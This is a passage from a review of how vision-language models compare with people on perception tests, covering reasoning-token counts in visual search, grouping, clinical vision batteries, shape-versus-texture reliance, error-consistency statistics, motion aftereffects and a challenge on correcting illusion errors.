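One version of the conjunction search was easier for people, but harder for the models, than a simpler version with fewer kinds of object. With 128 objects, the simpler version had 64 yellow circles and 63 blue squares around the target. The other had 42 yellow circles, 43 blue squares and 42 blue circles. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people ignored everything blue, which left 64 yellow circles to rule out in the simpler version but only 42 in the other. The models apparently did not use this shortcut, since they found the version with fewer yellow circles harder.

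### Counting reasoning tokens

Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, used the number of tokens that a model produces while reasoning as a substitute for response time. The main experiment had 400 displays of 4, 8, 16 or 32 letters. All six combinations of model and setting were perfect when only the target was red. The conjunction search separated them:

| Model | Accuracy with 32 letters | Extra tokens per letter, target present |
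|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | Does not reason before answering |
| o4-mini | 54% | No clear increase |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, thinking off | 90% | Does not reason before answering |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, thinking on | 98% | 2.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 4.98 |

The models rarely reported a target that was absent, so GPT-4o's 50% accuracy means it answered "no" to nearly every large display. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate and reasoned for longer on larger displays, much as people take more time. Going from 4 to 32 letters added about 140 reasoning tokens when the target was present.

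For comparison, Wick used about 76,000 trials from an earlier study of people, whose slope was 9.2 milliseconds per item with a target and 25.7 without one. Both models instead had steeper slopes with a target. GPT-5.5's were 4.98 tokens per item with a target and 2.94 without, and Opus 4.8's were 0.90 and 0.07. Wick takes this as a sign that the models don't check every item before answering "no", but adds that they may search in some way and then use extra tokens to confirm a target they have found.

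The reversal did not occur when GPT-5.5 searched for a black T among black Ls. Its slope was 12.5 tokens per letter without a target and 3.8 with one, and people's slopes are also steeper without a target. The reversal in the first task may therefore depend on colour or on the mixture of letters, and it is not a general difference between models and people.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 correctly counted the Ts among Ls in 99.3% and 96.7% of displays. Wick contrasts this with people, who tend to miss further targets after finding one. The contrast is weaker than it appears, because no people took this test and each display had only one to four Ts. People with unlimited time might also have done well.

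The last task asked whether a display contained a tilted bar among vertical ones, or the reverse. People find the tilted bar easily, so they should also easily confirm that there isn't one. Opus 4.8 reported a tilted bar in 49 of 100 displays that contained only vertical bars. GPT-5.5 made no errors but used a median of 241 tokens on these displays, compared with 69 when it had to rule out a vertical bar among tilted ones. The wording also differed, because one question asked about a "tilted bar" and the other about a "vertical bar". A tester could separate the effect of the wording by asking both questions about the same displays.

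### Whether tokens can stand for time

Some evidence supports using token counts as a measure of effort. Several models reasoned for longer about larger displays without being told to. Small letters don't seem to explain the increase, since GPT-5.5 used no more tokens on mildly blurred letters than on sharp ones when Wick blurred the displays. Its count rose only with severe blur.

GPT-5.5's average token counts also correlated with people's average response times (r = 0.73) across 16 combinations of task, number of items and target presence. Half of these combinations came from the easy colour search, where both measures were low and varied little, so much of the correlation could come from the difference between an easy task and a hard one.

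The main difficulty is that a model can answer without reasoning in text. Opus 4.8, which adjusts how much it thinks, used only three or four tokens to search for a T among Ls, regardless of display size, and got every display right. Its flat slope resembles pop-out, but the search may have taken place in the network's layers, which token counts don't measure.

A rising token count is ambiguous too. Five tokens are about enough to write down a letter and its colour, so a model that described everything in the image would also produce a steady slope. Even in people, a positive slope does not prove that they check items one at a time, because, as Zhang and colleagues note, it could also come from a limited-capacity process that handles all the items at once.

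Token counts are therefore a fair measure of how much one model writes about different displays, provided that the tester also reports accuracy, but not a fair way to compare two models or convert a model's effort into milliseconds. Wick recommends repeating the tests with a fixed thinking budget. A tester could also try several budgets to find the smallest one at which the model reaches, say, 90% accuracy. If this budget grows with the number of items, the extra reasoning is helping the model reach that accuracy.

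Human response times can also predict model errors. According to Wick, *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) found that models were less accurate on the geometry, counting and mental rotation problems that took people longer. This approach needs no reasoning tokens, so it also works for models that answer immediately.

### Grouping marks into wholes

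To read a chart with several colours, people have to see which points belong together. Gestalt psychologists began to study such grouping in the early twentieth century and described its principles, including similarity (people group things that look alike) and closure (people complete a shape from incomplete parts). Grouping may also explain why the row of squares reduces crowding, so a separate test of grouping would help to interpret a crowding result.

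*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on four tasks. The models were 15 image encoders, 7 open multimodal models and 23 closed ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

| Task | Test images | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| Name the object in a black silhouette, from 16 options | 80 | Ten people's answers to each image |
| Pick the odd one out of three colours | 120 | Similarity judgements from 20 people |
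| Count the colours in a scatter plot | 40 | A published limit of about 6–12 colours |
| Pick the odd one out of three objects | 500 | The choice most people made |

On the silhouettes, 34 of the 45 models were more accurate than the ten people, who averaged 72%. Error consistency measures how far two observers find the same images difficult. Only four of the 34 models matched people on this measure as closely as two people usually match each other. All four were closed models, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Other closed models from the same developers were about as accurate but matched people much less closely. The "benchmark accuracy" here is accuracy on the same silhouettes, so the comparison doesn't show how human-likeness relates to scores on general benchmarks.

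A model's performance on one task was a poor guide to its performance on the others, with rank correlations between tasks of 0.15 to 0.62. A tester therefore can't assume that a model that groups colours as people do will also group objects as people do. On the object task, none of the seven open multimodal models beat 39%, the score a model could get by always choosing the same position. Ten closed models did better than the best encoder, CLIP, which scored 49.8%.

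It is less clear how well the tasks test grouping. A filled silhouette already has a complete outline, so recognising it requires shape perception but little closure. Picking the odd colour from three patches measures colour similarity but doesn't require organising the patches into a larger pattern. Counting colours in a scatter plot comes closest to grouping, but there are no answers from individual people to compare with the models' answers.

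A more direct test could use a square grid of identical dots. People tend to see rows when the horizontal gaps are smaller than the vertical ones, and columns when they are larger. The tester could then set the spacing to favour rows and colour alternate columns differently, so that colour favours columns. Changing the spacing step by step would show where people and models switch between the two answers. The tester should ask how the dots appear to be grouped, because a grid physically contains both rows and columns.

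A poor result might reflect how a model was trained rather than a fixed limit on what it can do. Doshi and colleagues found that standard networks trained to recognise objects did not join separate fragments into a contour as people do, but some learned to after further training.

### Tests from the eye clinic

Neurologists and psychologists use batteries of standard tests to find out which visual abilities a patient has lost after a stroke or other brain damage. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* describes how Gene Tangtartharakul and Katherine Storrs gave such tests to the late-2024 versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used 51 tests from six batteries, 29 from clinical batteries and 22 from the MindSet toolbox.

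In some tests, the models had to name an object from an outline, a silhouette or an unusual angle. In others, they had to compare the lengths of lines, the positions of gaps in circles or the shapes of unfamiliar blobs. Most of the pictures were unlikely to be in the training data, because many of the clinical images were not available online and the researchers drew the MindSet images themselves.

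A score more than two standard deviations below the average for healthy adults counts as a deficit by the usual clinical standard. GPT-4o and Claude each fell below this line on 18 of 50 tests, and Gemini on 16. A typical healthy person would fall below it on about one test if scores follow a normal distribution. The three models had similar strengths and weaknesses. They recognised familiar objects as well as people or better, but did much worse at judging simple properties such as length and at separating overlapping shapes.

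Storrs says that a person with these results would probably be diagnosed with visual form agnosia, a difficulty in interpreting shapes. Such patients usually also have trouble recognising objects, but the models did not. Good recognition with poor shape judgement is extremely rare in people. She suggests that training data contain many pictures labelled with object names but few captions that give the exact length or position of a line.

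The format of the tests could explain part of the contrast. In most object tests the model had to name an object, whereas in many of the basic tests it had to compare two or three pictures. A model that has trouble comparing separate pictures would do badly on those basic tests even if it saw each shape accurately. A tester can check this by putting the shapes in one picture or by asking the model to describe each shape on its own.

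Under the clinical standard, a few errors are enough to count as a deficit on an easy test, because nearly every adult scores close to 100% and the standard deviation is small. The number of deficits therefore measures how widespread a model's problems are, but not how serious each one is.

No published study appears to have repeated the full set with newer models. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 failed tasks such as comparing two images and following a continuous line. On two variants they barely beat chance. In Watanabe's experiment, however, Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost always detected 10% differences between plain targets. Some of the basic weaknesses of 2024 may therefore have disappeared, so a tester should rerun the relevant tests before attributing those weaknesses to a current model.

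### Outline against texture

In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published a study in *iScience* that compared people with more than 200 neural networks. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports that they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes, which keep only the outline. Others showed only a texture, such as fur. In a third kind, many small copies of an object filled the picture, preserving its details but removing the usual overall shape.

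Every network did worse than people when the silhouette was the only clue, and none reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions. The networks varied widely in design and training, so a flaw in one design is unlikely to explain the results.

*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* supports the same conclusion. Its pictures combined the outline of one object with the texture of another. People named the outline correctly in 87% of trials and the texture in 56%. Five leading networks chose the outline in 35% and the texture in 27%. People were told which of the two to name, but the networks were not. Even when either answer counted as correct, the networks were right in only 61% of trials, less often than people were for the outline alone.

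These results seem to conflict with the other silhouette tests, where most of Athreya and Malladi's models beat people and the three chat models had no trouble naming silhouettes. Several differences could explain this. The chat models in the grouping study chose from 16 options, while the *iScience* images came from 48 categories. The encoders in the grouping study also had an advantage over networks trained only on photographs, because the researchers used other silhouettes from the same collection to work out which class each answer belonged to. The human average was also only 72%, so a model could beat people without scoring very high.

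For these reasons, a finding about 200 neural networks doesn't establish that a particular chat model can't recognise outlines. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, attributes much of the wider disagreement over shape and texture to differences in method, and argues that ordinary convolutional networks will keep relying on texture until their design changes. Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, reports that the leading hypothesis in the *iScience* study is instead that training on large sets of photographs is responsible. Training the same network on pictures in which only the outline identifies the object would help decide between the two explanations.

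### Choosing which test to add

The best test to add depends on which explanations remain after the illusion and crowding tests.

| Explanations to separate | Test | Informative result |
|---|---|---|
| An illusion, or poor judgement of length and size | Clinical comparisons of plain lines and circles | Errors without inducers point to poor judgement |
| Failing to see features, or failing to combine them | Search for a unique colour, then for a combination of colour and shape | Errors only in the combined search point to a binding problem |
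| Searching a display, or falling back on a default answer | Equal numbers of displays with and without a target | Errors almost entirely on one kind point to a default answer |
| Poor shape perception, or trouble comparing pictures | The same shapes in one picture and in separate pictures | Errors only with separate pictures point to the comparison |
| Reliance on outline, or on texture | Silhouettes and patches of texture from the same objects | A large gap in accuracy shows which clue the model uses |
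| Grouping, or responding to single marks | Grids of dots with different spacing and colours | Answers that follow the arrangement point to grouping |

Plain lines and circles are a sensible place to start, because a model that fails on them will also fail many of the other tests. Search is a sensible next step because it takes few calls. Wick's main experiment used 400 for each model, compared with thousands for a full measurement of illusion strength. All the tests should use the same answer format and similar image sizes. Otherwise, a difference between two results may come from how the tester asked the question.

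## Interpreting agreement and disagreement with people

The way a tester asks a question can also create or hide a difference between people and models. Suppose volunteers see a Müller-Lyer figure for a fifth of a second and call the line with outward fins longer, while a model generates several hundred tokens of reasoning about the same figure and calls the lines equal. The difference could come from how they see or from the time limit.

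### Performance and competence

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows from linguistics the distinction between competence, which is what a system knows or can do internally, and performance, which is what it does in practice. A native speaker who says "I swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim". Infants drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. They probably drop toys because they have poor control of their hands.

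The same reasoning can confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but this may be only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some signs but never the grammar, which is better evidence of a real limit on language learning than his failure to speak.

Firestone draws three rules from experiments on image classifiers:

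- Give the machine human limits. Tiny changes to an image's pixels can make a classifier mistake a cat for a dog, although people see no change. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of the networks, the changes needed to fool them also made the cat look like a dog to people who saw it briefly.
- Give people the machine's limits. Some classifiers label abstract patterns as a "crossword puzzle" or a "bagel", but they have to pick from a fixed list. People who also had to pick from a list chose the network's label more often than chance.
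- Adapt the task to each. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks below a critical size, when their accuracy collapses. The accuracy of networks seemed to decline gradually, but the researchers had selected the patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues selected patches by testing networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed too.

Nine convolutional networks performed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. The networks and the people chose between the same two answers, so a restricted vocabulary can't explain the difference. But those networks are old, and we can't assume the finding applies to current multimodal models without testing them.

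### Conditions for comparing illusions

People and models should see the same file, at the resolution the model receives. If a service shrinks the image, the tester can show people the shrunken copy or start with a smaller drawing. People and models should also get the same question and answer options. Firestone suggests that some networks may have failed to show illusions because they "misunderstood" which feature to report, as people sometimes do.

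Viewing time is harder to match between people and models. In the VLMBias study, people counted the legs of altered animals much more accurately when they had longer to look, so there is no single human score to compare with a model's. A brief flash mainly tests fast visual processing, and the nearest equivalent is a model that answers without reasoning. A model that reasons at length is closer to a person who can look as long as they like. It makes sense to test people with both brief and unlimited viewing, and models both with and without reasoning.

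A few solved examples can raise a score by revealing which answer the tester wants. GPT-4o's score on the size items in IllusionVQA roughly doubled after four solved examples. The tester should give people and models the same examples, or give none to either. People also learn during a long session, whereas a model that gets each image in a new conversation does not. Showing the images to each person in a different random order keeps this learning from favouring one condition.

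Some participants will know the illusion and answer "the same" from memory. The tester can ask them afterwards which figures they recognised and report their results separately. Excluding these participants would be a mistake if the figures were also in the model's training data. Real-difference images also help detect answers from memory, since a person or model that relies on memory will get them wrong.

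Many comparisons never measure human performance. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of "anthropofabulation", a term from 2013 for scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. The three students who took IllusionVQA got about a third of the classic distortions wrong, which shows why this is a risk. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance in human and machine learning comparison studies* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) treats measuring people as a problem that needs its own careful method.

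### Whether people and models fail on the same images

Two observers who each get 80 of 100 images right may fail on the same 20 images or on entirely different ones. Error consistency measures how far they fail on the same images, beyond what their accuracies alone predict. It is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, applied to correct and incorrect answers:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

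Here c_obs is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong. The other term, c_exp, is the share that would result if their errors were unrelated. For observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂,

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

If both accuracies are 80%, c_exp is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If the observers agree on 84% of the images, κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

| Result on 100 images | If errors are unrelated | Observed |
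|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 |
| Only the first observer right | 16 | 8 |
| Only the second observer right | 16 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 12 |

The observers share 12 errors instead of the expected 4. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images, 0 means their errors are unrelated, and a negative value means they tend to fail on different images. With 100 images, the 95% margin of error is roughly ±0.22, and reducing it to ±0.10 takes about 500 images.

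A difference in accuracy between two observers limits their κ, however similar their vision is. If one scores 95% and the other 60%, they can agree on at most 65% of the images, while the agreement expected by chance (c_exp) is 59%, so κ can't exceed about 0.15. If both observers get everything right, κ is undefined because there are no errors to compare.

Mixing easy and hard images inflates κ. Suppose that two observers both get 50 easy images right, and that each scores 60% on 50 hard ones, with unrelated errors. Each observer's overall accuracy is 80%. They agree on all the easy images and 52% of the hard ones, or 76% in total, so κ is 0.25. It is above zero only because both observers find the same images hard. The tester should calculate κ separately for each kind of image and each size of difference.

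For illusions, kappa also does not show the direction of an error. If a person says the top line of an equal pair is longer and a model says the bottom one is, both are wrong, so the formula counts this as agreement. A tester can instead apply kappa to the answers themselves ("top", "bottom" and "same"). The reversed images show whether both observers switch their answers when the inducers switch sides.

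A model's κ with people needs to be compared with the κ between two people, since people don't make identical errors either. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* (Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues, 2021) reviews earlier work in which networks and people had difficulty with the same categories of object but failed on different images. CORnet-S, a brain-inspired network with feedback connections, made errors like those of other networks and unlike those of people. But in Athreya and Malladi's silhouette test, four newer closed models matched people about as closely as people match each other.

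### Illusions in networks without language

Even a high κ doesn't show that two observers make their errors for the same reason. A multimodal model may recall what textbooks say about a figure. A network that has never processed text can't do this, so an illusion in such a network is better evidence that visual processing can produce the effect.

*Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (Ranka and Chopra, 2026) reports that Gomez-Villa and colleagues trained networks in 2019 to remove noise and blur from images. When the networks restored pictures of illusions, the brightness and colour of the output shifted in ways consistent with human perception. In 2025, Gomez-Villa and colleagues found similar colour shifts in the intermediate images of a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step. The magazine Nautilus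 describes a network from Japan's National Institute for Basic Biology that predicts the next image in a sequence. It responded to Benham's top, a spinning black-and-white disc on which people see colours.

Ranka and Chopra tested six denoising models and three models trained for other tasks, such as classification, on 35 colour illusions from GVIL. Each illusion has two regions that are the same colour but look different to people. The researchers added noise to each image, passed it through each model once, and compared the model's activity for the two regions at each layer. All six denoising models responded differently to the two regions, with a peak effect of at least half a standard deviation. The effects in the other three models were weaker.

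The controls are the best part of the study. In the main model, the difference between the regions was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large with the illusion's context as without it. Random pixels in regions of the same shape and position did not reproduce the effect. Ranka and Chopra also switched off the 140 channels (sets of artificial neurons) that distinguished the regions most strongly at one layer. This reduced the effect at a nearby layer by 43.8%, compared with an average of 4.7% for random sets of 140 channels. The reduction was smaller, with a median of 21.8%, when they chose the channels using some images and tested them on others.

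This activity may not amount to an illusion, because almost any network that mixes information between neighbouring parts of an image will respond differently to identical patches on different backgrounds. To resemble an illusion, the difference should also match what people see. For two greyscale illusions, activity in the best layers correlated well (0.70 and 0.78) with a computer model of human brightness perception. Across the 35 colour images, the average correlation was about zero. Ranka and Chopra rightly point out that the brightness model doesn't cover colour, but that leaves the main set of images without a valid human comparison.

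Their test with stronger and weaker inducers has a similar problem. The trained network's response rose with the strength of the Ebbinghaus inducers, with a rank correlation of 0.976, but untrained networks with random settings reached about 0.95. The direction of the effect varied among the untrained networks and was consistent after training, so the evidence for learning is that consistency rather than the steady rise.

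Surprisingly, the internal signal did not reach the output. Ranka and Chopra inserted activity from the illusion images into the processing of the control images, and the resulting pictures did not measurably change. A tester who looked only at the output would have concluded that the illusion was absent. Gomez-Villa's networks did show shifts in their output, so this result doesn't hold for every network that removes noise.

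### When the same error has different causes

Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions in Humans and AI*, give three reasons why brains and networks might develop the same illusions. Both must pick out the most informative features from limited input, both learn from real-world scenes, and image networks often compress and reconstruct what they receive. Similar errors could still have different causes. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, a brain might correct for distance while a network averages over the whole figure, and both would overestimate the shaft with outward fins.

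A model may also agree with people because it was trained to. Yang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained networks to reproduce people's responses to illusions. Such a network may be useful for predicting how a figure looks to people, but its errors are not evidence that it processes images as people do.

A multimodal model can also reach the same answer as people by applying a verbal rule. *Occlusion Edge Blur as a Perceptual Blind Spot in Multimodal LLMs* (Herrington and Swift, 2026) tested models on a depth cue that people use easily, the blur along the edge where one object hides another. The models had a systematic bias, probably because they followed the rule "sharp edge means closer" even when the image contradicted it. On images where the rule was correct, their answers would have looked like depth perception.

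Different networks show different illusions. In the studies that Lonnqvist and colleagues review, small networks showed White's illusion and several other classic brightness illusions but not the gradient illusion, while leading networks of the time did roughly the reverse. These mixed results are less surprising given that people don't seem to have one general mechanism for illusions. Someone who is highly susceptible to one illusion is often not unusually susceptible to another. Whether a network shares a mechanism with people therefore has to be determined separately for each illusion.

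For some illusions, researchers can't yet tell what a model's agreement or disagreement with people means. Cheng, Rosario and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks reveal candidate computational mechanisms underlying anomalous motion illusions*, note that there is no generally accepted explanation of why people see the rotating snakes illusion. Rosario and Kriegeskorte (2025) note that studies have produced conflicting results on whether networks reproduce the effect. A network that reproduced it could suggest a hypothesis about human vision, but researchers would still have to test that hypothesis on people.

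Brain recordings offer a more direct comparison. For a decade, researchers have argued that networks are brain-like because their internal activity predicts that of neurons. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) also tested whether neurons predict the networks' internal features, using 1,320 images of animals, faces and everyday objects. The networks predicted the neurons fairly well, but the neurons predicted many of the networks' features less well. This imbalance did not appear when neurons in one brain were used to predict neurons in another. A network can therefore contain a part that resembles the brain and much that doesn't, and an illusion might come from either. The parts that matched the brain also predicted human behaviour better, so researchers have reason to look there first for the source of an illusion.

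Apart from brain recordings, the best evidence comes from changing the figure in many ways. A network's agreement with people is less likely to be a coincidence if the effect grows, vanishes and reverses at the same fin angles and lengths for both. New figures make the test stricter, because no text describes them and people's answers to them are not yet known.

### Studying the differences

Lonnqvist and colleagues doubt that reproducing human illusions is a sensible goal for a model of vision. Researchers don't know whether most illusions are flaws in the visual system or useful features of it. People also vary greatly, and some aren't fooled by certain illusions at all. So if a network doesn't reproduce an illusion, it is unclear whether to reject the network as a model of human vision or ignore the result as a detail.

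Some researchers think crowding is a better test because objects in the real world nearly always have neighbours, so any visual system has to deal with clutter. They would reject any model of human vision that doesn't reproduce both crowding and uncrowding. This criterion already rules out many networks, but some with an explicit stage for separating objects meet it.

One proposed alternative is to study networks as biologists study another species. A biologist can learn about flight from the differences between bats and birds without regarding a bat as a failed bird. Networks can recognise objects without first separating them from the background, and apparently with little use of shape. Vision scientists had long debated whether recognition required this separation. Now that they know it doesn't, they can ask what people gain from it.

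This approach suits people who test multimodal models, since they usually want to know how a model behaves and don't need it to be a theory of the brain. But it makes fair comparison more important, because a difference caused by a time limit or a shrunken image isn't evidence about how people or models see. Testers can still learn from similarities. In Communications of the ACM, Gomez-Villa hopes to use generative models to learn more about human vision, perhaps by discovering tricks the brain uses that nobody has noticed yet.

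### What a missing illusion shows

A study from York University describes in detail an illusion that people have and networks apparently lack. In this form of the motion aftereffect, after someone watches a pattern drift to the right for a while, a stationary object appears slightly to the left of its true position. The image of the object is the same whether or not the person watched the pattern first, so any shift must come from the observer.

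Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026), in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object position*, first measured the effect in 22 people. They watched drifting stripes for 30 seconds, with three-second top-ups later, then saw an object for a tenth of a second and clicked where its centre had been.

The researchers also recorded neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of macaque monkeys, an area involved in recognising objects. They trained a linear decoder, a simple program that calculates an object's position from the neurons' activity, on recordings made without prior motion. They then applied it to recordings made after three seconds of drifting stripes. They used the same kind of decoder on the networks' internal activity.

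| Observer | Shift after rightward motion | Shift after leftward motion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.20° left | 0.13° right | 0.33° |
| Monkey IT cortex | 0.71° left | 0.14° right (not significant) | 0.84° |
| SlowFast, a video network | | | 0.019° |
| ConvRNN, a video network with feedback | | | −0.002° |
| Five image networks with added fatigue | | | −0.0002° to 0.0018° |

(A positive difference is in the human direction. The differences come from unrounded values.)

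On a screen 57 centimetres away, the human difference is about three millimetres. The monkeys' neurons shifted in the same direction, but the match is only partial. Their difference was two and a half times as large as in people, despite the shorter exposure, and only the shift after rightward motion was statistically significant. The monkeys also only looked at the screen, so nobody knows where the objects appeared to them.

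The networks had information about position, so a lack of it does not explain their failure. The decoder recovered horizontal position from VGG-16 with a correlation of 0.84, compared with about 0.60 for the monkeys' neurons. But ordinary image networks could not have passed the test, because they process each picture separately and retain nothing from earlier ones. Yakubovskaya and colleagues therefore added a form of fatigue to five of the networks, making the activity of their units decay over time as it did in the monkeys' neurons, but this still produced almost no shift.

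SlowFast and ConvRNN are more informative because they process video. The paper describes SlowFast as having no systematic shift, but the model's mean shift of 0.019° across 40 images, with a standard deviation of 0.024°, is about five standard errors above zero. SlowFast therefore appears to have a real aftereffect, in the same direction as the human one and about 6% as large. An earlier abstract from the same laboratory, *Motion adaptation induced object position bias in macaque IT and SlowFast video recognition models* (Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues, 2024), reported that SlowFast showed a bias similar to the one in monkeys. The small effect could help to explain that claim, though the two reports differ on its size.

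In another experiment, the researchers calculated how motion had changed the monkeys' neural activity and imposed the same change on three image networks. The decoded positions then shifted as they do in people. This shows that the networks' internal features can represent such a shift, but not how a network could develop one, because the imposed change came from neurons that already showed the shift.

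Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026) concludes from the study, published in *Current Biology* in autumn 2026, that AI must process visual history as brains do to work safely and intuitively with people. The experiments don't support that conclusion, because they did not test whether people work better with a system that shares the aftereffect. A shift of 0.33° would be an error for a system that has to report where an object is.

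The networks in the study were also not multimodal models, and some were many years old. To test a current multimodal model, a tester would give it a video of drifting stripes followed by a stationary object, then ask for the object's coordinates. The tester would need versions with leftward, rightward and no motion. They would also have to check which frames reach the model, because software that keeps only a few frames per second can make drifting stripes appear to stand still or move backwards. If that happened, a missing aftereffect would not be evidence of how the model handles motion.

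## Correcting a failure without teaching the model the test

The DataCV challenge, a 2026 competition at the CVPR conference, asked teams to correct a model's failure to notice real differences in familiar figures. Teams had to answer yes-or-no questions, based on VI-Probe, about original illusions and altered versions whose targets truly differed. According to Wang and Wang, who took part, teams could change the prompt, edit the images or give the model tools, but they couldn't retrain it.

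After such a change, the model may score higher because it compares the targets better or because a program does the comparison for it. It may also score higher because it has learned a new rule, such as "famous figures in tests usually contain a real difference", which is no more reliable than the textbook answer it replaces.

### Editing the image first

*Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that scored 90.48% in the challenge with Claude Opus 4.6. For most illusions, a program weakens or removes the parts of the image that cause the illusion before the model receives it. In the Ebbinghaus figure, the program keeps only the orange pixels, which deletes the surrounding circles, and then folds the left half of the image over the right. If the orange circles differ in size, a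 ring appears where they don't overlap. In the Poggendorff figure, a slanted line passes behind a bar and its two visible parts look misaligned, so the program fits a straight line to one part and extends it across the bar.

These edits make most of the comparison unnecessary. The model has to detect a ring, which is much easier than comparing two sizes, so the high score isn't evidence that it judges size better.

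The edits also require the program to identify the illusion, which it does from words in the question, such as "size" or "aligned". This worked perfectly on the challenge's standard questions, but "Do the two segments lie on one line?" contains none of the keywords and would trigger only a general enhancement. If a tester redrew the Ebbinghaus figure with green circles, the orange filter would delete the targets. Zha and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not extend to new illusions.

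The full system left most of the Müller-Lyer images unedited and relied on a prompt that names the illusion and adds, "Only answer NOT EQUAL if the difference is truly dramatic". This instruction gives the model a new rule to remember and could lead it to call two shafts equal when their lengths differ by 10%. The system got 98.57% of the original images right but only 82.38% of the altered ones.

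On a sample of 63 images, the team reports 98.41% accuracy, compared with 62.75% for the same model without help and 74.51% with general sharpening and contrast. This comparison is doubtful because the scores of all six simpler methods are possible with a set of 51 images, but most are impossible with 63. The team also used this sample to decide how many repeated answers to combine.

Blurring requires less knowledge of the figure. Rostamkhani and colleagues blurred their hidden pictures, turned them grey and sharpened the result to imitate a person squinting. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 67.97% on digits, 48.73% on clothes and 83.99% on animals, gains of 30 to 50 points. The model still had to recognise the shape, so the filter aided its vision more than replaced it. But the filter relies on the answer being in the coarse shape. Its first step blurs over a window 61 pixels wide, which would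 hide a difference of a few pixels between two lines.

### Prompts and solved examples

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Shortcuts*, changed only the prompt. They told the model not to estimate lengths or angles, to separate the targets from the background and to question its first answer. The model got 70.48% of the original images and 67.62% of the altered ones right. They give no score for the same model without the prompt, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

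Their list of nine teams shows why both figures are necessary. One team had the highest accuracy on originals, 83.33%, and the lowest on altered images, 34.76%. (Guo's and Zha's teams both report finishing second, with overall scores of 69.05% and 90.48%, so the two placements probably come from different rankings.) A prompt can also move errors from one kind of image to the other. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5 to look carefully, its accuracy improved on altered size illusions but fell sharply on the originals.

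*Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026) reports a test that made the images and wording of VLMBias counting questions less familiar. Alam turned the pictures upside down and asked models to report the number of "ITEMs", where one ITEM meant one leg or other counted object. Average accuracy across 14 models rose from 11.6% to 20.7%, and every model improved. Neither change gives away the answer, so familiarity had probably been keeping the models from counting as well as they could. However, in the animal example, the new wording also asked for the "visible legs in this image" instead of "the legs of this animal", which may explain part of the gain.

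Solved examples had a larger effect in Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. Each prompt included 16 pictures with correct answers before the question, and about half of the pictures were altered. The largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, gained 27.2 points on altered pictures, such as a three-legged peacock, and 2.9 on ordinary ones. In the counting task, it gained 29.4 points on altered animals but lost 6.3 on ordinary ones. The examples may have biased the model toward unusual leg counts as well as making it rely more on the legs shown in the picture.

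A second experiment supports the view that the models already had the visual information needed to answer. The researchers gave no examples and instead blocked the parts of the encoded image that most strongly identified the animal. Gemma-4 31B's counting accuracy rose from 40.9% to 58.8%, and blocking the same number of random parts helped less. But solved examples did not reliably help models count 8 to 16 plain shapes, and they made the answers worse for some numbers. Examples are therefore useful for diagnosing errors, because if they correct one, the model probably had the ability and wasn't using it.

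### Cropping, zooming and measuring

A program that counts the pixels in each shaft would give the right answer for most computer-drawn Müller-Lyer figures. The challenge banned such measurements because they bypass the model's vision. Using a program instead of the model's vision may be the best way to read gauges, if the program can find the right line in a real photograph.

The model also has to interpret the measurement correctly. Wang and Wang gave their model a tool that reads colour values. When the tool returned two shades of grey one step apart on a scale of 256, the model called them "effectively the same". In other images, JPEG compression had given slightly different values to two originally identical areas, and the model reported the difference as real. The tester has to decide beforehand how large a difference must be to count, and should save images without lossy compression.

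Wang and Wang say that their system performed consistently when the test set included rotated versions of a figure, but they give no overall accuracy with tools. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) made a more informative comparison by asking eight models about altered images, such as a bird with an extra wing, first with the plain image and then with a crop or an enlarged view of the relevant part. Although these images were not classic illusions, the usual answer also conflicted with what the image showed.

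| Model | Accuracy on plain altered images | Change with the better of the two views |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.6% | +11.8 points |
| GPT-5 | 46.7% | +4.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 27.5% | +0.5 |
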